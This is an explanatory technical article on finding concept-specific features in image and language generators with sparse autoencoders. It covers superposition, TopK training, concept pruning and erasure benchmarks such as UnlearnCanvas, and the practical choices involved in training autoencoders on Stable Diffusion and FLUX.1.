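# Finding Concept-Specific Features in Generative Models with Sparse Autoencoders and Sparse Activation Layers

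## Why concepts are hard to find in single neurons

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text or images after training on a large collection of existing ones. An image generator that can produce a watercolour of a dog must store information about both dogs and watercolour in its weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to know which parts of a network represent a given concept. A concept here is anything a person can name and recognise in the output, such as an object, an artistic style, a language or a topic. Locating concepts would let researchers check what a model has learned, or remove one concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style, without changing the rest.

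A neuron is a single unit of a network that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. Concepts are usually hard to find in single neurons because one neuron tends to represent several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders and sparse activation layers are two attempts at a better unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse activation layer also limits how many units are active at once, but it is part of the generative model itself. Both are meant to make each unit represent one concept and different concepts use different units.

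### Where the activations come from

A text-to-image diffusion model is at bottom a remover of noise. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, describe the training step: take an image x₀, mix it with random noise ε to get

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

and train the network to predict ε from x_t. The number a_t falls as the step number t rises, so late steps are nearly pure noise. To make a new image, the model starts from noise alone and removes a little of it at a time, typically over 50 or 100 steps. Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the image experiments in this field, does all this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result into pixels at the end.

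A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoising network is a U-Net, whose layers shrink the image to a coarse grid and then enlarge it again. Many newer generators instead use a transformer, which keeps one grid size throughout. Within the U-Net's transformer blocks, self-attention shares information between different places in the image, cross-attention brings in the prompt, and a feed-forward network then processes each place separately.

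An SAE receives activations recorded while the model generates an image. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a method for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion, records the output of one cross-attention block at every denoising step. Each record is an h × w grid of positions, each of which holds d numbers and corresponds to a patch of the image. *SAeUron* treats every position as a separate training example and discards its location. A 16 × 16 grid over 50 steps would yield 12,800 activation vectors from a single image.

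A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, with no grid or denoising. At each layer it holds one activation vector per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) takes these vectors from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. For both kinds of model, the input is a vector x of d numbers, and the mathematics from here on is the same.

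### Three concepts in two neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains polysemanticity as a form of compression, so it need not be a fault in the training. The paper assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activations extend in that direction. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so their directions cannot all be at right angles.

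The smallest interesting case has three concepts and two neurons. If the concepts are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement Elhage and colleagues find has the concepts' directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For example, "dog" could point along (0.87, 0.5), "watercolour" along (−0.87, 0.5) and "snow" along (0, −1), where the first number is the activation of neuron 1 and the second that of neuron 2. To read a concept back, we multiply the activation vector by the concept's direction entry by entry, add the products, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

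| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Dog" read back | "Watercolour" read back | "Snow" read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| watercolour | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog, watercolour | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 outputs 0.5 for a dog and 0.5 for a watercolour. Viewed alone, it appears polysemantic, and its output doesn't distinguish the two. The pair of neurons together perfectly identifies any concept that appears by itself, but signals partly cancel when concepts appear together. In a watercolour of a dog, "dog" and "watercolour" each register at half strength. If the dog is also in the snow, the three signals cancel completely. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

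The drawback of sharing neurons matters more when concepts often occur together. If each of the three concepts appears independently in one image in twenty, only about 5% of the images that contain any of them contain two or more. If each appears in half of all images, the figure is 57%. Rare concepts are therefore better suited to sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues observed this when they trained small networks to represent five artificial concepts of unequal importance with two neurons. When all the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger spaces have room for far more concepts than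 this example suggests.

These are toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition in Stable Diffusion or GPT-4 is still a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one, and sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that it is true.

### The basic sparse autoencoder

If a model does store concepts as overlapping directions, the task is to recover those directions from a large sample of activation vectors, with no labels to help. An SAE attempts it in two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline,

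z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries, and z holds the activations of the autoencoder's n hidden units, where n is usually much larger than d. W_enc is an n × d matrix of learned weights and W_dec a d × n matrix. The learned vectors b_pre (d entries) and b_enc (n entries) shift the values up or down, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Column by column, the decoder computes

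x̂ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n,

where d_i is the i-th column of W_dec. A hidden unit together with its column is a feature, and the column is its decoder direction. (Many papers also apply the word "feature" to the property of the input that the unit is supposed to detect. That property is a concept, and whether a feature matches one is exactly what needs testing.)

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

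L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations in z, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty turns features off, but it also weakens the ones that stay on. Suppose one feature points exactly along x, which has length a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, always below the true value a. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this shrinkage in a small test network. It kept the same features on and refitted only their sizes, which raised the activations of an L1 autoencoder by 22.5%.

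The TopK rule avoids the problem. It keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and k directly sets how many features can be active. In Bal's test, the same refitting changed the activations of a TopK autoencoder by only 0.05%. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4.

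The triangle shows why sparsity should push a feature towards one concept. One possible set of decoder directions for those two neurons follows the neurons, with one feature for each neuron going up and one for each going down. Another set follows the three concepts. A dog, at (0.87, 0.5), needs two features from the first set, with activations that sum to 1.37, but only one from the second, with activation 1. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the concept directions. Under TopK with k = 1, the concept directions reconstruct the dog exactly, while the neuron directions leave a squared error of 0.25.

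The loss contains no term for meaning, and the L1 penalty can favour the wrong features. If dogs in the training images almost always come in watercolour, the two concepts might together give the vector (0, 1). Separate features for them would incur a penalty of 2λ, while one merged "watercolour dog" feature would incur λ, so the autoencoder should learn the merged feature. Width also causes problems. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a feature for each, and still be "completely structure-less". Less extreme versions of this are common. One concept may divide among several features (feature splitting), or a specific feature may take over part of a general one's role (feature absorption).

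An autoencoder can reach a low loss without finding the right concepts, and Bal measured this gap in a small network. The network, built on the design of Elhage and colleagues, had 32 artificial concepts and 8 neurons, and it represented 22 of the concepts. He trained autoencoders with 128 features on its activations and counted a concept as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true one (1 means the same direction).

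| TopK setting | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| k = 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| k = 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| k = 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| k = 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

The autoencoder with the best reconstruction had by far the worst dictionary. On average, fewer than two of the 32 concepts were present at a time, so k = 13 left a lot of room for features that matched no particular concept. In a real model, nobody can determine the right k from the data, because the number of concepts present at a time is unknown.

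### The older idea of sparse coding

*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the unsupervised learning of sparse representations to Olshausen and Field. In 1996 they looked for a set of small image patterns that could reproduce any patch of a natural photograph by adding together only a few of them. The patterns they obtained resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which suggested that the brain might use a similar code. Their approach, sparse coding, has the same decoder as an SAE but no encoder, so it must solve an optimisation problem for every new input to find which patterns to use.

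Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced that slow search with one matrix multiplication and a sort. Their network computes all the hidden activations, keeps the k largest, reconstructs the input from those, and backpropagates the error through only those k units. They also proved that this method selects the k correct units if kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁), where μ is the largest absolute inner product between any two decoder directions of length 1, and z₁ and z_k are the largest and smallest of the k true activations. In the triangle above, μ is 0.5, so the guarantee just holds for one concept at a time and fails for two. Directions that lie close together are therefore a problem for the encoder as well as for the person interpreting it.

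Makhzani and Frey found that, on images of handwritten digits, units learned tiny local fragments with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40. With very small values of k, a few units were selected early in training, and the others stayed "dead" because they never received a correction. To avoid this, they started training at k = 100 and gradually lowered it to 15. Their TopK rule is now used in autoencoders trained on a finished model and, in some recent work, inside the generative model itself.

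### Looking for concept neurons directly

A second network would be unnecessary if each concept had its own small set of parts in the original model. Several groups have searched Stable Diffusion for such sets, and their results look encouraging at first.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, started from a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular cat. They defined a loss L that is low when the model reproduces that cat on request and still draws other cats normally. For each weight θ in the attention layers they searched, they checked whether moving it slightly towards zero would lower the loss, which is true when θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0. They added up this product at successively smaller values of the weight and selected the weights whose total passed a threshold. When they set all the selected weights to zero, the model drew the cat in the photographs. The weights selected for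 one subject made up 1.32% of the attention weights on average. In one layer, the sets selected for a cat and a wooden pot had only 2.42% of their weights in common.

This is weaker evidence for separate storage than it looks, because the experiment answers a somewhat different question. Liu and colleagues use "neurons" to mean individual weights, and switching these off produces the subject instead of removing it. The model had presumably never seen this cat, so the selected weights are unlikely to be where it stored the cat. They are a sparse edit that steers the model towards it. Two random sets of 1.32% each would also share about 0.7% of their combined members, so if that layer is typical, the cat and the pot share more weights than expected by chance. When Liu and colleagues searched for both subjects jointly, the result shared 53.27% of its weights with the two separate sets put together.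 They regard this as close agreement, but it also means that nearly half the set depends on how one searches.

To remove a concept, Chavhan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and scored the weights in the second matrix of each feed-forward network. A weight's score is its absolute value times the overall size of the activations that pass through it, a measure called Wanda that was developed for shrinking language models. They called a weight "skilled" if its score on the Van Gogh prompts was in the top 2% of its row and higher than its score on the plain prompts. They then pooled the skilled weights from the first ten denoising steps and permanently set them to zero.

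After an object was removed, an image classifier still found it in only 1.8% of the images on average, compared with 80.4% accuracy on the objects that were meant to remain. The pruned weights made up about 0.12% of the model. This share is small partly because the method's 2% cut-off limits how many weights each step can contribute. But ten steps with entirely different weights could have reached nearly 20% of the matrices searched, and the actual figure stayed below 3%, so mostly the same weights must matter from one step to the next.

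When Chavhan and colleagues removed the English springer, a breed of spaniel, a few other breeds disappeared too. Trying to switch the gender of people in images sometimes removed the person altogether, and they warn that erasing a very large number of objects at once may lower overall image quality. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) located concept neurons by how much their activations changed after a concept had been erased. They decided against deleting those neurons because they had no guarantee that each belonged to only one concept, and some neurons control general properties such as colour or material. Superposition would lead one to expect these problems, because a method that can only switch the model's own parts on and off will also affect other concepts that share those parts.

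### UnlearnCanvas, the common test

Researchers who remove a concept from a model also need to measure what else disappeared. Most image studies in this area use *UnlearnCanvas*, a test set by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024). They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object (dogs, towers, waterfalls and so on) and used a commercial service to convert every photograph into 60 artistic styles. The evaluation uses 50 of the styles and keeps ten in reserve. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images for 20,000 steps, so that it could draw every object in every style, and trained two image classifiers, one for style and one for objects.

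The classifiers provide three scores. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated from prompts naming the removed concept in which the classifier does not detect that concept. In-domain retention is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining styles after one style is removed. Cross-domain retention is its accuracy on concepts of the other kind, which in this example are objects. Higher is better for all three. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. None of the four uses a sparse layer: ESD fine-tunes the model away from the concept, UCE rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula, SalUn fine-tunes only a selected part of the weights, and SEOT alters the encoded prompt.

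| Method | Style: unlearning | Style: in-domain | Style: cross-domain | Object: unlearning | Object: in-domain | Object: cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |

ESD and UCE remove styles equally well, so unlearning accuracy alone does not distinguish them, even though UCE also ruins about half of the objects. The score also counts any image in which the classifier does not detect the target as a success, even if the image is bad. After ESD removed an object, the model mostly drew shapes without a clear subject, which counted as successes because the classifier labelled them "sea" or "trees". A high score also does not mean that the concept is gone from the model. When Zhang and colleagues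 searched for prompts that would bring it back, unlearning accuracy fell below 60% for every method.

The design of the test set can also affect how cleanly features separate. In the fine-tuning images, every style appears equally often with every object, so the style carries no information about the object. An autoencoder trained on UnlearnCanvas images therefore gains little from learning a merged feature such as "watercolour dog". In ordinary pictures, some concepts tend to appear together, such as snow with huskies or oil paint with portraits, so features that separate cleanly on UnlearnCanvas may not separate as cleanly on the images people generate.

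## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image generator

Training an autoencoder on an image generator requires choosing a place in the model, one or more denoising steps, a set of training images and the number of features. These choices, made before the search for any particular concept, limit what that search can find. An autoencoder attached to a part of the model that mostly adds colour and texture may have no good "dog" feature, even if its reconstruction error is small.

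### Text encoder, U-Net or transformer

The text encoder is the simplest place to start because it runs before denoising and has one activation vector per token, so there is no image grid or sequence of steps to handle. In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) attached an autoencoder to the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They point out that users can then specify a concept by typing it. Most image generators also rely on the same few text encoders, so one autoencoder can serve several generators. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) also steer Stable Diffusion through its text encoder.

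The features of an autoencoder trained on the text encoder describe the prompt rather than the picture. An image generated from the prompt "a street in Amsterdam" may well contain bicycles that the text encoder never represented. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that the text encoder is less likely to reveal the concepts that the image network itself uses.

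In a U-Net, researchers usually train the autoencoder on a cross-attention block, where the prompt influences the image. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this in *One-Step is Enough* for SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They recorded each block's update, which is its output minus its input and so contains only that block's contribution. An autoencoder trained on the full output would partly describe what earlier layers had added.

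In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) needed very strong interventions in a U-Net's middle block to move objects around. They suspect that some of the original information bypassed the block through skip connections, which carry activations past the middle layers. They expect diffusion transformers to have less of this problem.

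It is less obvious which layer to pick in a transformer, because it has a long row of similar layers. Shabalin and colleagues worked on FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, and concentrated on layer 18 because it lies halfway through the model's parameters. Surkov and colleagues chose the same layer for a smaller experiment on FLUX.1. The layer's activations were larger than those of other layers, and switching it off or changing its activations strongly affected the image. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on five layers of each of two transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and mostly used the middle layer to edit images.

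### Which blocks carry style, objects and composition

Researchers can find out what a block does by switching it off and looking at the resulting images. Surkov and colleagues did this for the 11 cross-attention blocks of SDXL Turbo, using five prompts, and kept the four blocks with the largest effects. Switching off down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects, while switching off up.0.1 removed most colours and textures. Block up.0.0 seemed to add local details, and the researchers found the effect of the middle block, mid.0, hard to describe.

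Cywiński and Deja ran the same kind of test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the blocks have different names. Removing up.1.2 eliminated the style almost completely. The evidence for an "object" block is weaker, because objects were still visible without up.1.1, although removing it degraded them more than removing any other block. This suggests that style depends heavily on one block and that several blocks contribute to objects.

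Cywiński and Deja trained a separate autoencoder on each of these two blocks, one for styles and one for objects. The style features and object features cannot overlap because they belong to different autoencoders. The results can therefore show whether two styles or two objects use separate features, but not whether a style and an object do.

A few images judged by eye are weak evidence, so Surkov and colleagues also built a test called RIEBench. It has 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one prompt asks for a pig and the other for a bunny. The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the pig and the bunny. The researchers ranked the features of all four blocks by how much more active each was in one marked area than in the other, moved the top features from one image into the other, and counted how many came from each block.

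Most of the features for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1. Other edits, such as replacing an object or changing its pose, used more features from up.0.0 than from any other block. Few features came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because it strongly affects the image in other experiments. One likely reason is that the two images in a pair already have similar layouts, so features for composition hardly differ between them.

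The blocks also differ in how local their effects are. When Surkov and colleagues strongly turned down a feature in up.0.1, the pixels where it had been active changed about 4.7 times as much as the other pixels. For down.2.1, the ratio was only 1.3. However, a block can contain information about an image's layout even if another block determines that layout. Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from each of the three blocks they studied in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

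### One denoising step or many

The activations of a block change as noise turns into an image. Surkov and colleagues avoided this complication by training on images that SDXL Turbo made in a single step. They then tested the autoencoders on longer runs, using explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

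where x̄ is the average activation vector. Explained variance stayed high over four steps of SDXL Turbo and even over 20 steps of the original SDXL, a different model. After the first few steps, the active features also changed little from one step to the next.

This stability is partly a property of the activations themselves. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) found that assuming Stable Diffusion 1.5's activations stay the same for ten steps, after adjusting for scale, explains 57% of their variance. Almost any reasonable set of features would therefore look stable from one step to the next.

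Tinaz and colleagues instead trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps to see when concepts appear. They named a feature after an object if the area where it was active matched the object's outline in the finished image closely enough. With these labels, they predicted where each object named in a new prompt would appear.

Even at the first step, the predicted and actual areas had an average overlap of about 0.26, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. If the two areas were the same size, about 41% of each would lie inside the other. This is a rough match, but the model's own estimate of the final image shows nothing recognisable yet. By the middle step, the predictions were nearly as good as at the end.

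The features could predict the layout without influencing it, so Tinaz and colleagues also intervened on them. In one experiment, they tried to move one of ten objects, such as a dog or a phone, into a chosen quarter of the image. In another, they turned up a feature for "cartoon", "painting" or "sea and sand" throughout the image. They counted the second edit as a success if the image became more similar to the feature's labels according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

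| Step | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen look | Average gain in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| last | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

A random position would be right 25% of the time, so moving objects works only early on. Changing the look of the image works best at the middle step. The 78% at the last step overstates the effect, because any increase in similarity counts and the visible changes were limited to minor details of texture. The interventions meant to move objects were ten times stronger at the first step than at the middle step. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results between those steps, because the weaker intervention at the middle step already distorted the images.

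Cywiński and Deja found a similar pattern with a different test. When they tried to identify objects and styles from their features' activations, styles became easier to recognise later in the process than objects did. Searching for a style at the first step, or for an object's position at the last, is therefore likely to miss the relevant features.

With separate autoencoders for different steps, feature 500 at the first step has no particular relation to feature 500 at the middle step, so researchers have to match the features afterwards. Tinaz and colleagues matched them by comparing their labels. Cywiński and Deja trained a single autoencoder on all 50 steps, so each feature keeps the same identity throughout. The autoencoder also worked when they generated images in 100 steps. They still scored the features separately at each step when looking for a concept, because the same feature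 can matter at one step and not at another.

Most generators run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerate the difference between the results. This is called classifier-free guidance, and it means researchers must choose which run's activations to train the autoencoder on. Tinaz and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the run with the prompt learned features that predicted the layout more accurately, even though they reconstructed the activations less well. In one block at the first step, explained variance was 65.3% with the prompt and 77.7% without it. Perhaps there is less to represent when the prompt is empty and the image is still noise. Cywiński and Deja trained only on the run with the prompt but applied the autoencoder to both.

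### Separating new content from old

An autoencoder could also receive the activations from several steps as one long vector. Each feature would then represent a pattern across those steps, such as a texture that appears halfway through and stays. But if most of the content carries over from one step to the next, the autoencoder has to reproduce the same content for each step, and its features contain little information about when something happened.

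Yeung and colleagues remove the predictable part first. They take six moments from a 50-step run and fit a linear prediction of each moment's activations from those of the moment before. Only the error of this prediction, the residual, goes into the autoencoder:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the scaled activation vector at moment i, and W_i and b_i are the fitted weights. The autoencoder's input is the first activation vector followed by the five residuals.

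Suppose a tiger's stripes first appear at the third moment with strength 1, and 90% of their strength normally carries over from each moment to the next. The raw activations along the "stripes" direction are 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, while the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An autoencoder trained on the residuals can represent the stripes with a feature tied to the third moment.

The trained features mostly behave this way. Yeung and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributes to each of the five transitions between moments. For 64% of the features, a single transition accounted for at least three fifths of the total squared contribution. Without the residuals, this was true of only 4%.

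They then tested whether the features reveal when the prompt was switched during generation. They started generating an image from one prompt and switched to another at one of four points, for example from a prompt about a cat to one about a tiger. A linear classifier had to identify the switch point from the resulting change in feature activations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

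| Autoencoder | Correct, all features | Correct, best five features | Explained variance of activations | Explained variance of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| residuals, all moments together | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| raw activations, all moments together | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| residuals, one autoencoder per moment | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| raw activations, one shared autoencoder | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

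Separate autoencoders do best when all features are used, because each feature belongs to one moment and therefore shows the time. With only five features, this advantage nearly disappears. The residual version is the only one that can both follow a feature through the whole process and identify fairly well when changes happen. On a diffusion transformer, it also scored 80%, compared with 51% for a shared autoencoder and 33% for guessing.

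Yeung and colleagues' method is better at detecting when something changed, but there is no evidence yet that its features match nameable concepts more closely. They write that five features are not enough to identify the kind of edit, and they trained only one autoencoder of each type, on one layer of each model.

### Training images, width and sparsity

Most of the autoencoders above were trained on images of everyday subjects. Surkov and colleagues used 1.5 million captions from LAION-COCO, a large collection of machine-written captions for web images. Each image produced a 16 × 16 grid of activation vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. Tinaz and colleagues used only 200,000 captions and trained each autoencoder for about an hour on one graphics card.

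Others chose their training data with particular concepts in mind. Cywiński and Deja wanted features for the objects and styles in UnlearnCanvas, so they used 80 short prompts for each of its 20 objects and added the names of the styles. To get features for nudity, they added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" to 30,000 ordinary captions. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained their autoencoder for unsafe content on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and evaluated it on the same prompts.

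These autoencoders are all trained without labels, but the choice of prompts still provides some guidance and strongly affects the results. When Cywiński and Deja trained on only half of the styles, removal succeeded for nearly 100% of the images in those styles and for 51% in the others. A rare concept contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to devote a feature to it.

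The number of features, n, and the number active at once, k, vary widely:

| Autoencoder | Attached to | Input size (d) | Features (n) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, unsafe content | text encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 768 | 3,072 | 32 |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram, styles | text encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 768 | 49,152 | 64 |
| Surkov and colleagues | U-Net, SDXL Turbo | 1,280 | 5,120 | 5 to 160 |
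| Tinaz and colleagues | U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 10 or 20 |
| Cywiński and Deja | U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,280 | 20,480 | 32 |
| Yeung and colleagues | U-Net, Stable Diffusion 1.5, six moments | 7,680 | 3,840 | 50 on average |
| Shabalin and colleagues | transformer, FLUX.1 | 3,072 | 64,000 | 64 |

These numbers don't come from theory. Kim and Ghadiyaram chose theirs by trying several settings on their target tasks and checking how stable training was. Surkov and colleagues varied k and n separately and found that explained variance kept rising with both, so it doesn't indicate where to stop. They studied individual features at k = 10 but used k = 160 to edit images. The larger value gives a better reconstruction, but in Bal's toy network, the settings with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest concepts.

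Another disadvantage of a fixed k for images is that a patch of clear sky gets as many features as a patch with a face in it. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B activation vectors, so the number of features can vary between patches. With two patches and k = 2, for example, the face could get three features and the sky one.

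Cywiński and Deja used this rule with k = 32, so a 16 × 16 grid had 8,192 active features on average, but individual images had from 5,103 to 11,276. Detailed patches got more features than backgrounds. To generate images with the trained autoencoder, they went back to a fixed k.

Superfluous features may be a problem under ordinary TopK. Tinaz and colleagues noticed that some features were active only in a certain corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses such features to reduce its error a little further when it cannot find k meaningful concepts in a patch. If so, BatchTopK should help, but Cywiński and Deja also saw many active features in the corners when using it.

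Another explanation is that these features represent position. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers that identified a patch's place in the grid from its activations in SDXL Turbo with more than 95% accuracy. An autoencoder that reconstructs such activations well has to represent position somehow, even though people are unlikely to search for a concept like "bottom left corner".

The choice between TopK and other ways of enforcing sparsity may matter less. Olson and colleagues compared three types of autoencoder on models that recognise images. TopK reconstructed unfamiliar kinds of images well, but the type of autoencoder made little difference to how useful the features were for classifying them.

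### Keeping features alive

Under TopK, features that lose out early in training tend to stay dead, as Makhzani and Frey found. Most of the image studies deal with this by adding the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used for language models:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and ê is an attempt to reconstruct e using only dead features. A dead feature is commonly defined as one that has not been active for the last 10 million training vectors. Training ê to match e pushes the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Surkov and colleagues, Tinaz and colleagues, and Kim and Ghadiyaram all use 256 dead features for ê and set α to 1/32.

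This is often enough in a U-Net. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features at the end of training. Cywiński and Deja found none in their style autoencoder but some in their object autoencoder.

Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the features died when they trained a sparse autoencoder on FLUX.1, with or without the auxiliary loss. Fewer than 1,000 survived, yet the autoencoder still explained over 60% of the variance. This seems to happen because a few dozen directions account for most of the variation in the model's activations. Suppose the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Missing a tenth of the variance along the first adds 10 to the average squared error, while ignoring the second completely adds only 1, so the features concentrate on the first.

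To reduce the number of dead features, the researchers whitened the activations before training, rescaling them so that every direction varies equally. This brought the share of dead features below 30%. A simpler method, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked about as well.

Whitening and the residuals of Yeung and colleagues both leave the autoencoder's design alone and change which errors count. Squared error gives more weight to large variations, but the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that correspond to concepts. Shabalin and colleagues suspect that in FLUX.1 these directions may encode noise or position, among other things.

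### Judging the features before looking for a concept

Explained variance is the usual first check. Cywiński and Deja reported about 82% in the object block and 80% in the style block. Tinaz and colleagues reported between 45% and 65% at k = 20 on the runs with a prompt, with the highest values at the first step. These figures are not directly comparable, since Cywiński and Deja used a larger autoencoder and a model fine-tuned on a narrow range of images.

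A more direct test is to replace the original activations with the reconstruction and see what happens to the image. Surkov and colleagues did this for 100 prompts. They measured the change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look (0 means identical). The results for down.2.1, the composition block, were:

| k | Features | Explained variance | Change in the image (LPIPS) |
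|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% | 0.338 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% | 0.304 |
| 10 | 640 | 62.8% | 0.289 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% | 0.258 |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9% | 0.229 |
| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% | 0.219 |

Higher explained variance doesn't always mean a smaller change in the image. The autoencoder with k = 20 and 640 features explains less variance than the one with k = 10 and 5,120 features, but it changes the image less. The same is true in two of the other three blocks. Explained variance is even more misleading for comparing blocks. At k = 10 with 5,120 features, down.2.1 has the highest explained variance of the four blocks but also by far the largest change in the image, presumably because a small error in composition can move a whole object, while one in texture may go unnoticed.

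Researchers rarely replace the original activations with the reconstruction. Surkov and colleagues add or subtract decoder directions, and Cywiński and Deja add the reconstruction error back after changing the features. Both methods protect the image, but anything the autoencoder failed to capture reaches the next layer unchanged. If part of a concept lies in the unexplained 20% or 50%, changing the features cannot remove that part.

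An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately but learn a poor set of features, as happened with FLUX.1. Xu and colleagues compared 150 autoencoders, with three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the input, and found that some reconstructed the activations accurately while using only a small part of their features. They therefore also checked how many features were active in at least 64 different images, since a feature with fewer examples is hard to interpret. A feature that is active almost everywhere cannot be specific to one concept, but Cywiński and Deja found very few of these.

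Surkov and colleagues also estimated how specific the features are without naming a concept. For each feature, they took ten images in which it was strongly active and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to one another. In down.2.1, the average similarity was 0.76 for features and 0.65 for the model's own neurons, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. In the middle block, the features' advantage over neurons was much smaller, 0.70 against 0.67.

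A feature whose strongest examples are very similar may still be inactive in other images where it should be active. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature of down.2.1, then generated images from the 100 captions that best matched each description. On average, the feature was active at one or more positions in only 60% of these images, compared with 6% for a random baseline. They attribute the missing activations to imprecise descriptions and images that didn't follow the caption, but feature splitting or absorption could produce the same result.

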